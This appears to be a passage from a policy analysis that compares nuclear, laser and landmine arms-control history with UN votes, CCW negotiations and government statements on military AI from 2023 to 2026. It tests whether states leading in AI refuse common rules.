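The superpowers valued nuclear weapons at least as highly in 1968 as in 1946, yet they wrote the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) together. The treaty let the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons. All other members had to promise never to acquire any and to accept inspections. In return, they could have civilian nuclear technology, and all members promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

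President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Every new nuclear state would have reduced the advantage of those that already had the bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union supported a rule against new nuclear states because it protected that advantage and required little of them. Their support is the strongest evidence against the idea that a state will refuse common rules on a technology it prizes.

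The leading states still had to make concessions. Washington gave up a plan for a NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles, which West Germany would have shared, because Moscow would not accept it. States without nuclear weapons obtained a review conference every five years and a 25-year limit on the treaty, after which members would decide whether to extend it.

Other states recognised that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty favoured the existing nuclear powers. India called it discriminatory and has never joined. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, but 21 states abstained, including France. Even so, France and China joined in 1992, members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, and about 190 states now belong. Nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy feared.

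Many NPT members without nuclear weapons remain dissatisfied with the slow pace of disarmament. In 2017, 122 states adopted a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone, in talks that no nuclear-armed state attended. The NPT also fails Ruggie's test of multilateralism because it has separate rules for the nuclear powers. Judged by the size of its membership, it would be one of the great successes of cooperation between states, but some members have complained about its terms for more than fifty years.

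A state that leads in AI could try something similar, such as backing a rule against the spread of the most powerful models while keeping its own. It would have to offer other states something in return, as the nuclear powers did with civilian technology. It would also lack the nuclear powers' main practical advantage, which is that enriched uranium and plutonium are difficult to make and inspectors can weigh them, because anyone who has a model's files can copy it.

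### Blinding lasers, 1995

By the early 1990s several armies were developing lasers that could permanently blind soldiers from far away. Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross had campaigned against them since 1986. The United States at first resisted a ban, partly because its forces used lasers to measure distances and mark targets and it did not want a rule that cast doubt on those uses. In 1995 Human Rights Watch published details of American programmes, and a Chinese company was offering a portable laser at arms fairs.

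That September the Pentagon renounced lasers designed to blind people permanently. In October members of the CCW, the convention under which states now discuss autonomous weapons, agreed on a protocol banning them. The same month the US Army cancelled a rifle-mounted laser it had been about to produce. The protocol was the first ban on a weapon before its use in battle since states outlawed exploding bullets in 1868. More than a hundred states are now parties to the protocol, including the United States, China and Russia.

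The ban covers only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. It allows lasers that merely dazzle and those that blind by accident when used for another purpose. The United States therefore gave up a weapon it could do without while keeping the lasers it valued. It also had a reason to want other states bound, because a weaker army could have blinded American pilots with a cheap laser.

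The case has little bearing on the third step of the claim, because the leading state changed its mind before other governments had much time to accuse it of acting unilaterally. It does show that a forum where any state can block a text can ban a weapon. However, the conditions were favourable, including the early timing. Pearson notes in *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism* that armed forces have already used AI in Ukraine and Gaza, so for many military uses it is too late to agree on rules before deployment. That may still be possible for systems that do not yet exist.

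### The landmine ban, 1997

Talks on landmines also began in the CCW. In 1996 its members agreed to ban mines that metal detectors cannot find and tightened the rules on recording and clearing minefields. According to EU Non-Proliferation eLearning, this fell short of what campaigners wanted, and Canada organised a separate conference for states ready to go further, where no single state could block the text. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a CCW conference in November 2026 declined to authorise treaty talks. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons may therefore face the same choice between staying in the CCW and negotiating outside it.

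President Bill Clinton had championed a mine ban early on, but his government wanted an exception for the Korean peninsula, where it relied on mines to slow a North Korean invasion. The other negotiators refused, and the United States stayed out. China and Russia also stayed out. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) counts 122 states that signed the treaty in 1997.

This appears to refute the fourth step of the claim, since the leading state refused a common rule and the others made one without it. The political scientist Margarita Petrova argues that the bans on landmines and, in 2008, on cluster munitions gained momentum *because* great powers opposed them. If she is right, a refusal by the leading state can bring other states together, as American opposition to the International Criminal Court helped bring France and Russia together.

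But landmines were a cheap, old weapon that most states could give up. The refusal to join the treaty had little to do with technological leadership, and states outside it gained no great advantage over its members. Other governments would find it harder to give up military AI while the leading powers kept theirs.

### Did the ban change what non-members do?

A treaty without the largest military powers might still influence them. Bower (2015), in *Norms without the great powers*, calls such treaties a puzzle for theories of international relations because they lack the states those theories consider most important.

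The best evidence of an effect comes from the United States. Abramson (2026) notes in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that the country produced no new landmines, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none that the treaty bans until it supplied Ukraine in 2024. It also paid more for mine clearance than any other country. The Biden administration called the transfer to Ukraine a "limited exception" to its own policy, which suggests it felt some need to justify itself.

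This record does not prove that the treaty caused the restraint. The United States had stopped exporting landmines in 1992, five years before the treaty existed, so the same public campaign may have produced both the restraint and the treaty. The treaty may not have changed its members' behaviour either. Peace Science Digest, summarising 2018 research by Gleditsch and colleagues, reports that a government's earlier non-use of mines may explain both why it signs and why it complies, so signing itself may have no effect on states. The researchers found more evidence of an effect on rebel groups, which seem to use fewer mines after they formally commit to a ban.

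Other non-members show little restraint. According to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), Russia, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran have recently laid new mines. Mines and unexploded munitions killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, more than a quarter of them in Myanmar. The ban has therefore influenced, at most, non-members that cared about their reputation for humane conduct.

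### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty on 27 December 2025. Finland followed in January 2026 and Poland in February, on the dates that MAG, a mine-clearing charity, had given in advance. All five border Russia and cited its invasion of Ukraine as their reason. The treaty's terms bar Ukraine from withdrawing during a war, so it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. ABC News puts membership at 162 states, down from 166. The net loss is four because Lebanon joined while the five were leaving.

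A few days before the Baltic exits took effect, news broke that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had cancelled Biden's restrictions. His directive of 2 December 2025 lets American commanders use landmines anywhere in the world. All five withdrawing governments had given notice by August, so the directive cannot have caused their decisions. They left because of Russia, a neighbour that had never joined the ban and that is central to Abramson's account of their reasons. For these countries, Russia was a critical state in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense. A ban that Russia ignored did not protect them, and they concluded that it restricted only their own forces.

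The remaining members expressed "regret" over the withdrawals and declared that the treaty does not allow suspension, but they disagreed about how strongly to respond. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, thought this response too weak. Canada also regretted the withdrawals but, according to Delval and Rogers, blamed Russia. In Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms, a dispute about whether the rule suits countries under threat could remain one about how the rule applies. It would become more serious if those countries persuaded others that landmines are an ordinary weapon. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce landmines again, and the president of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention warned in 2026 that Polish production and use could reverse nearly thirty years of progress.

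The ban worked well for 25 years without the largest military powers, then lost members in the region where one of those powers went to war. A ban on autonomous weapons without Russia or China would put their neighbours in the same position, probably sooner, because software improves faster than landmines.

### Comparing the cases

How highly the United States valued a technology is a poor guide to whether it accepted rules on it. What the rule would do to its advantage is a better one:

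| Proposed rule | Value of the technology to the United States | Effect on its advantage | American response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Very high | Kept the monopoly until the later stages | Proposed it |
| Soviet counter-proposal, 1946 | Very high | Ended the monopoly first | Refused |
| ABM Treaty, after 1983 | High | Blocked defences in space and across the country | Reinterpreted it, then left |
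| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Very high | Preserved it | Helped write it |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Low | Hardly any | Resisted, then accepted |
| Landmines, 1997 | Low, except in Korea | Removed an option in Korea | Refused, but mostly complied until 2024 |

The two rows for 1946 are the most informative because they involve the same weapon and government, and only the terms differ. The second step of the claim should therefore be narrower. A state that values a technology wants to avoid rules that would take away its advantage, but may work hard for rules that would keep others from catching up.

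The effect of a refusal on cooperation seems to depend on the forum. The Soviet Union could stop the Baruch Plan with a veto, and American opposition has kept the space treaty out of negotiations. Canada moved the landmine talks to a forum where no state could block an agreement, and the US refusal mattered much less.

Five cases are too few to establish either pattern, and these were not chosen at random. They are well-known episodes, picked with their outcomes already known because they seem to support the claim or count against it. A different five, including chemical weapons or cyberattacks, might support a different conclusion. The United States was the leading state, or one of two, in all five cases, so they cannot be used to distinguish how leading states behave from how the United States behaves. China might treat a lead in AI quite differently.

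AI also differs from these weapons in who makes it. In 1946 the American government owned the country's atomic plants and the material they produced, so it could have handed them over. Private companies build most advanced AI, sell it around the world and employ the people who understand it. A government that signed an AI treaty would have to make those companies comply, and they could lobby against the treaty before it signed. Pearson adds that AI development is far more opaque than nuclear weapons development. Foreign governments may find it hard to tell whether a new model reflects a state's strategy or a company's commercial plans, and may blame the state either way.

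## How states have voted and negotiated on AI, 2023 to 2026

Votes in the General Assembly test the claim more broadly than five episodes from weapons history, because nearly every state takes part and votes again each year. The First Committee votes in October or November, and the full Assembly usually votes in December. A total of 164-5-8 means that 164 states voted for, five voted against and eight abstained. The resolutions are mild and not binding, so a government can support one while opposing any treaty, and a vote against one is therefore more informative than a vote in favour.

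### Autonomous weapons in the General Assembly

Austria and a changing group of co-sponsors have put forward a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | Opponents in the First Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164-5-8 | 152-4-11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161-3-13 | 166-3-15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156-5-8 | 164-6-7 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
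| 2026 | 163-5-9 | – | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The eight states that abstained in the committee in 2023 were China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. In 2025 the abstainers were Argentina, Burundi, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, according to the roll call in the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). Burundi then voted against in the full Assembly, bringing the number of opponents there to six.

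The United States voted for the resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, then against it in 2025 and 2026. Hardly any other state followed. The share of votes in favour was 93% in 2023, 91% in 2024 and 92% in both 2025 and 2026. The number in favour fell to 156 in 2025 because only 169 states voted in the committee that year, compared with 177 in each of the others. There is no sign in these totals that perceived American unilateralism was weakening support for rules on autonomous weapons.

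Sponsors can also keep a majority by asking for less. In 2023 the Assembly requested a report from the UN secretary-general. In 2024 it arranged two days of consultations in New York, which 96 states attended in May 2025. In 2025 it only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges". The campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) that the resolution did not specify where or when. In *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), the group had already blamed "a small number of highly-militarised states" for narrowing the 2024 text. The group campaigns for a treaty and did not name the states. If it is right, the pressure to weaken the resolution began while the United States was still voting for it.

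The list of sponsors has shrunk too. Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) lists 43 sponsors, including Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Denmark and Czechia. The group's lists for 2024 and 2025 have 27 and 31 sponsors, and neither includes those five countries. All five still voted in favour in 2025. Sponsoring a text takes more commitment than voting for it, so this may be an early sign that support is weakening among America's European allies. But the five countries stopped sponsoring before the American vote changed, and the war in Ukraine is an equally good explanation.

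The committee also voted separately on eleven paragraphs of the 2025 text. The United States opposed only four of them, including one that no other state opposed. China abstained on all eleven. Japan and South Korea voted for the resolution as a whole but abstained on two of the paragraphs that the United States opposed, while Latvia, Lithuania and Romania abstained on three. These allies therefore shared some of Washington's specific objections but did not think they justified a vote against the whole text.

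### Military AI and nuclear command

The Netherlands and South Korea introduced a broader resolution on military AI in 2024. The First Committee approved it by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions; only Russia and North Korea voted against. A year later the United States, Israel and Burundi joined the opponents. Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) gives the 2025 committee vote as 166-5-5, while Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* gives 163-5-5. The full Assembly vote was 167-5-5, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. China neither opposed the text nor abstained.

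The American delegation said the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Klare connects this objection with President Trump's talk of a race for global dominance in AI. The objection fits the second step of the claim, since it concerns control over a technology the delegation called critical. But the delegation did not mention a lead or a rival, and its complaint about global governance would apply to UN work on many other subjects.

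The main addition to the 2025 text was three days of informal discussions in Geneva, which the UN secretariat estimated would cost about $77,600. The Dutch delegate said the sponsors did "not presume a fixed endpoint" and wanted states to move at their own pace, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript. The resolution would not have limited any American system, though an American official could reasonably reply that treaties often begin with modest meetings.

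Other governments objected for different reasons. Russia complained that the text promoted an "exclusively Western approach", exaggerated the risks of military AI and favoured the REAIM summits, which it considers exclusive. Iran called the idea of "responsible" use ambiguous and insisted that a few countries must not monopolise new technologies. Belarus wanted clearer definitions and preferred existing forums. Russia and Iran objected to common rules partly because they saw the rules as serving the leading Western states, which is nearly the reverse of the claim that the leader refuses rules others want.

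The committee held its first vote on AI in nuclear command systems in 2025. It approved the text by 115 votes to 8, and the full Assembly adopted it by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions each time. The nine opponents in the Assembly were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Assembly demanded that humans keep control of these systems, including any that use AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated. Several opponents had already given their own assurances of human control. They may have objected to the General Assembly supervising that promise, or to linking it to the elimination of nuclear weapons.

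### The talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva

The more detailed work on autonomous weapons takes place in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In 2023 they instructed a group of experts to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group could therefore prepare the contents of a treaty without promising one. The Netherlands chaired the group and revised its draft, known as the rolling text, from session to session.

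In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The number willing to negotiate grew by about two-thirds in the year after the United States began voting against the General Assembly resolution. American opposition may have encouraged some states, as Petrova argues great-power opposition did with landmines, but the draft had also improved and the group's deadline was approaching.

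On 5 September 2026 the Dutch foreign minister announced that all 128 states had agreed on a text on lethal autonomous weapons. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes it as defining these weapons and as a first step towards possible treaty talks. Because the group works by consensus, the United States and Russia cannot have blocked the text. Both were still willing to help write common language, though both would vote against the Assembly's resolution the following month.

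The CCW's Review Conference in November was to decide what to do with the text. Before it opened, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Guterres, who had set 2026 as the deadline, asked the delegates for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

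They did not agree to that, and after a week of talks the conference ended on 21 November with a decision to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker wording to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. It also notes that the decision leaves open whether any future measures would be binding. States had set aside the same question in 2023.

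Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could be viewed less favorably. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots regretted the "watered-down mandate". Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that campaigners mainly blame Russia, and that both Russia and the United States want fewer restrictions on developing autonomous weapons.

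The outcome supports the second step of the claim and part of the fourth. The states that wanted negotiations accepted a weaker text to keep the objectors in the talks, much as a group accepts a rule of 2 instead of 6 when the leader has little to lose by acting alone. But the consensus rule would have given one determined opponent the same power even without a lead in AI. Russia, for example, which campaigners blamed most, trains few of the world's leading models.

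### Summits on military AI and the UN's scientific panel

The REAIM summits produce declarations that states can sign or ignore, so no state can block them. At The Hague in February 2023, about 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a call for responsible military use of AI. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 endorsed a more detailed document, including the United States but not China. At A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration. Britain, France and South Korea signed, but the United States and China did not.

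This drop is the clearest numerical sign of weaker cooperation on AI. Pearson blames the rivalry between the two powers, neither of which seems willing to give up an advantage for the sake of caution, and notes that the Biden administration led the early dialogue before the Trump administration turned against it. The figures are only roughly comparable, because states can add their names after a summit closes and the declarations differ. Some governments may also have declined to sign the Spanish text because of its contents. Still, we would expect such a drop if other states sign only when the leading states do. There was no similar drop in the General Assembly.

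The United States was more isolated in the vote on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly created the panel without a vote in August 2025 and approved its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. China, Russia and most of America's allies voted in favour. The American delegate argued that the UN was overreaching and that it should not dictate AI governance.

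Under the models of technology races, a state has no reason to oppose such a panel, because the panel cannot slow down any laboratory and better public knowledge of AI's risks might help a leader as much as a follower. The American government could have had other reasons to vote no, such as a general distrust of the UN or a fear that the panel's findings would later justify binding rules. The other states went ahead anyway, so the refusal did not weaken the institution in this case, although it may have reduced the panel's access to American information.

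### Do states with more AI oppose rules more?

If AI capability leads states to refuse common rules, the most capable states should support these resolutions less often. The 2025 committee vote on autonomous weapons allows a rough comparison between eight states with substantial AI or military technology industries (China, France, India, Israel, South Korea, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the other 161 states that voted. Four of the eight withheld support. Israel and the United States voted against the resolution, and China and Türkiye abstained. Only nine of the other 161 states, or about 6%, withheld support.

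The result depends on which states count as capable. Canada, Germany, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates also have strong AI sectors, and all five voted in favour. If they are included, four of thirteen capable states (31%) withheld support, still about five times the rate among the rest. Capability is therefore somewhat related to withholding support, but most of the capable states supported the resolution.

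AI capability also does not explain why most of these states withheld support. Belarus, Burundi, Nicaragua and North Korea have no AI lead to protect. Russia has used drones on a large scale in Ukraine, and that experience may matter more to its vote than the quality of its language models. Poland, which abstained, borders Russia and was preparing to leave the landmine treaty. Ukraine did not vote on the autonomous weapons resolution in the 2025 committee. A government under threat may not want to give up a weapon it might need, even if it is far behind in AI.

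Possession of nuclear weapons was a better guide to the vote on nuclear command. Six of the nine opponents in the Assembly have them: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. France and Britain support rules on autonomous weapons and military AI, so they opposed this text as nuclear powers and not because of their AI capability alone. Together with the United States, they had also asked for votes on many of that year's nuclear disarmament resolutions, most of which did not mention AI. This fits the history of earlier weapons, in which states mainly resisted rules that would reduce an advantage they already had.

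A statistical study would compare states' votes with their AI capability, controlling for the size of their armed forces, their alliances and the threats they face. It would have trouble separating these influences because only thirteen states were outside the majority in 2025, and many of them were large military powers or close partners of one. Votes on individual paragraphs provide more variation. India, for example, supported the 2025 resolution as a whole but abstained on three paragraphs.

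### Capability or a change of government?

Comparing the same state over time avoids some of these problems, because its size, location and neighbours hardly change in two years. The table shows the eight states again, with three others whose positions changed.

| State | Autonomous weapons, 2023 | Autonomous weapons, 2025 | New leadership between the votes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | For | Against | Yes |
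| Israel | Abstained | Against | No |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | No |
| Türkiye | Abstained | Abstained | No |
| India | Against | For | No |
| United Kingdom | For | For | Yes |
| France | For | For | No, same president |
| South Korea | For | For | Yes |
| Argentina | For | Abstained | Yes |
| Poland | For | Abstained | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Abstained | For | No |

AI improved enormously between the two votes, and all eleven states had better systems by the second. Only Argentina, Israel, Poland and the United States became less supportive. India and the United Arab Emirates became more supportive while investing heavily in AI, and the other five did not change position. If growing capability made governments less willing to accept rules, most of the eleven should have become less supportive.

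A change of leadership fits the American case better. The United States had the strongest AI industry in both years, but its vote changed only after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Argentina has no comparable AI industry. Javier Milei became president there in December 2023, and by 2025 the country was abstaining on autonomous weapons and military AI and opposing the text on nuclear command. It also joined Israel and the United States in opposing a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East, which nearly every other state supported.

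Britain and South Korea changed governments but kept voting the same way. Poland's vote changed under a new government, but that government was friendlier to international institutions than the last one, so the threat from Russia is a more likely cause. Israel had the same prime minister in both years. It may have come to value its military AI more after using it in Gaza, or it may have followed the United States, which began voting no in the same year as Israel.

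China's record at the REAIM summits is the best evidence that stronger AI makes states less cooperative. China endorsed the declaration in 2023 but declined to endorse those of 2024 and 2026, when its AI was far stronger. The same government was in power throughout, so a change of leadership cannot explain the shift. But the documents also became more detailed, and the government may have disliked their contents or their sponsors. China's votes on autonomous weapons were the same in 2023 and 2025.

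The 2025 resolution on military AI also differed from the 2024 one by adding the Geneva meeting. The United States might have opposed the start of a UN process under any president, even after supporting a discussion of principles. This could explain the American reversal on military AI. It is a less convincing explanation for the reversal on autonomous weapons, because the 2025 text on those weapons asked for less than the one the United States had supported the year before.

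### American votes on subjects unrelated to AI

The main alternative explanation is that the United States turned against international bodies in general. The most direct test of this is how it voted on other weapons.

The clearest example is a resolution on the illicit trade in small arms, which Colombia, Japan and South Africa put forward each year. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote from 2022 to 2025. *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the First Committee approved it on 29 October 2026 by 178 votes to 1, with no abstentions and only the United States opposed. The article takes the totals from the UN's record of the meeting, which gives no reason for the US vote. The resolution mainly aims to get states to carry out a 2001 programme against illegal arms sales, so the United States had no technological lead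 to protect by opposing it.

The vote was one of several such changes. These are First Committee totals, drawn from the United Nations' *In Nearly 50 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 15 Drafts* for 2024, Reaching Critical Will for 2025 and 日本時事新聞 for 2026:

| Resolution | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit small arms | No vote | No vote on the whole text | 178-1-0 |
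| Arms Trade Treaty | 154-0-24 | 148-1-24 | 151-1-25 |
| Cluster munitions | 139-1-38 | 131-2-41 | 138-1-38 |
| Landmines | 166-1-15 | 154-1-23 | 158-2-20 |
| Autonomous weapons | 161-3-13 | 156-5-8 | 163-5-9 |

The United States opposed none of the five in 2024 but all of them in 2026, when it was the only opponent of the first three. It also cast the only vote against a resolution on homemade bombs, which passed with 176 votes in favor and two abstentions. That vote is especially hard to explain by military advantage, because American soldiers have been among the main victims of such bombs.

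The United States had already extended this shift to other subjects in 2025. It requested recorded votes on two outer space resolutions that the committee had approved without a vote in 2024. Only Israel and the United States opposed the one on preventing an arms race in space, which passed by 174-2-1. The United States alone opposed a text on the treaty banning nuclear tests, which passed by 172-1-4. It also requested a vote on the annual report of the UN Disarmament Commission, which passed by 168-1-0.

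The United States may have had specific reasons for some of these refusals. It was planning space-based interceptors for Golden Dome, and Iran's delegate told the committee that, the week before the AI votes, Trump had announced plans to resume nuclear testing. A state that wants to keep such options open could oppose both texts without disliking the UN. The refusals on small arms, homemade bombs and the Disarmament Commission's report are harder to explain this way.

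The United States still lets some of the committee's resolutions pass without a vote. It did so for resolutions on the CCW and the Biological Weapons Convention in 2025, and for a separate text on helping states to collect illegal small arms in 2026. It also joined the September consensus on autonomous weapons. It opposes many texts but not all, so its view of a particular subject can still affect its position.

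AI is unlikely to have caused the wider turn by convincing American officials that their country no longer needed partners. Trump's first administration left the Paris climate agreement and UNESCO several years before AI became a central concern of American foreign policy. The order of the refusals gives slightly more support to the idea that AI was a cause. The United States opposed the AI texts in 2025, a year before it opposed the one on small arms, so AI was among the first subjects on which the new policy took effect. The government may have opposed the AI texts sooner because, as its delegation said, it considered the technology critical.

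### Rivalry, industry pressure and the case of China

The United States and China took opposite sides on the scientific panel, which China supported, but both withheld support from the autonomous weapons text in 2025 and declined to sign the declaration in Spain. These votes do not look like a simple contest between the two countries, which would usually put them on opposite sides. Two rivals that each want room to develop their weapons could easily reach the same position without coordinating. Rivalry may therefore explain why each refuses rules, even though it does not predict how they vote on a particular text.

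Industry pressure is difficult to see in voting records. If it explained American votes, one would expect the government to single out rules on commercial models, but it has also resisted limits on weapons, including texts on landmines and cluster munitions that no AI company has much reason to oppose. Klare notes that the American objection to international controls echoes arguments by technology industry leaders, so companies may have influenced the reasons officials gave, even if they did not cause the votes.

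China may fit the second step of the claim better than the United States does, because its refusals are less general. In 2025 it co-sponsored the resolution against an arms race in space and supported a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East. But it abstained on every paragraph of the autonomous weapons text put to a separate vote, and it stopped endorsing the military AI summits without any change of leadership. The United States' refusals extended to small arms, where it cast the only vote against one text. China also votes against some nuclear texts, has supported other UN work on AI, and would give up less than the United States under its own space proposals. Still, its record is closer to what the claim predicts, which is that a government will accept common rules in some fields and avoid them for AI weapons.

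## What governments say and how other states read it

A vote records what a government decided, but not why. Officials give their reasons in speeches and strategies, though they tailor these to the audience. The most useful statements for testing the claim are those in which an official rejects common AI rules on the grounds that the country is ahead or has to stay ahead.

### American objections to global governance

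The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. The plan predicted that the country with the largest AI industry would set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. That expectation is the first step in the argument that AI capabilities can weaken multilateral cooperation. The plan also said that bodies such as the UN and the G20 had promoted burdensome rules or come under Chinese influence, but it called for American diplomats to argue for lighter rules within those bodies rather than leave them. Chatham House sees the plan as an attempt to shield industry from hard regulation.

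In 2026 American officials rejected the idea of global AI governance. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told a summit in New Delhi in February that the United States "totally" rejected it, arguing that AI could not thrive under bureaucracies and central control, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In June the deputy secretary of state, Christopher Landau, called AI governance through the UN or the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization a "myth", as IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports. Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) adds that he did not want to stifle something "bigger than the industrial revolution". The next day Kratsios warned the Security Council that talks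 on AI must not "drift toward global governance".

None of these objections depends on being ahead in AI. Trump told the same Assembly in 2018, when few leaders mentioned AI there, that the United States rejected "the ideology of globalism". A general turn against international bodies would explain such an old objection at least as well as AI capabilities would.

American officials refer to their country's lead in AI more directly when they discuss China. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is very close to the second step of the claim, although "guardrails" could include domestic rules. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that American laboratories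 had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The Trump administration therefore has both motives. It dislikes international bodies, so it would probably have opposed a UN authority on AI even without a race. The race gives it another reason to resist limits, including ones it might negotiate directly with China.

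### Asking the G20 not to build anything

The United States holds the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, until its leaders meet in Miami in mid-December 2026. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, reports that a White House official said before a preparatory meeting in North Carolina on 1 September that the United States would ask the other members not to create new institutions for governing AI. Canada signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety. That same week, the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, told G20 finance ministers that cyberattacks using AI were the most immediate threat to financial stability.

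Stan points out that the American request concerns procedure. The United States is asking others not to set up bodies that could write rules, rather than proposing rules it prefers. A state that only wanted to keep its own freedom to act could let the others build an institution and stay out of it, as the United States did with the landmine ban. By trying to block the institution, the United States could weaken cooperation directly, whatever the other members think of its motives.

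American officials want other countries to cooperate with them on AI. In New Delhi, Kratsios urged governments to pursue "real AI sovereignty" by building on American technology, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects global AI governance*. At the Security Council, he said that allies and partners should share in AI's benefits. Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg similarly wants "innovation sovereignty", his term for countries specialising and working with trusted partners instead of making every part of the supply chain at home.

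This could simply be a way to sell American products, but it could also let the United States influence other countries' use of AI without accepting any limits itself. A government that ran its tax office and hospitals on American models would have much to lose from a later dispute with Washington. Gruber describes a similar "go-it-alone power", which lets a group of states change the choices open to everyone else.

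### The companies asked for rules

If industry pressure explained the American position, one would expect the heads of leading AI companies to oppose international rules as well. Several of them did the opposite at the Security Council on 23 September. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman called for common standards to measure what AI systems can do and how risky they are. Anthropic's Dario Amodei made three proposals:

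- narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons;
- systems that let states assess the most advanced models and verify one another's commitments;
- common tests for misuse and loss of control, together with a way to notify other countries of serious incidents.

At the same meeting, Kratsios rejected new governance structures, saying that worries about control were not a reason to pause AI's development or constrain it in this way (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*).

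Companies may lobby in private for something different from what they support in public, and chipmakers may disagree with the laboratories. Chatham House notes that AI companies have commercial reasons to resist transparency and verification rules. But the American government was more hostile to international rules than two of its leading AI companies were in public, so pressure from those companies is unlikely to be the main cause of its hostility.

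### China's case for common institutions

Chinese officials usually present their country as a supporter of multilateral cooperation. At the Security Council, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for equal attention to development and security (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). China also backed the UN's scientific panel and led the founding of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

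China also accuses others of misusing security arguments. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it opposed exclusive groups and the use of technological monopolies to hold other countries back. Its diplomats regularly say that Washington defines national security too broadly to justify controls on chips. Those controls are unilateral, and in November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict China's access further, including to overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. But China has used export controls too. According to Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), it answered American tariffs in 2025 with controls on rare earths, which cut supplies to the United States and other countries.

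The Chinese government values AI as highly as the American one does. In its 2017 AI plan, it described the technology as strategic and as a new focus of international competition, and aimed to make China a world leader in it by 2030. In its 2019 defence white paper, it predicted that warfare would become "intelligent". Its support for multilateral cooperation on AI varies by subject. It supports UN work on civilian AI, but has abstained in votes on autonomous weapons and stopped endorsing the summits on military AI.

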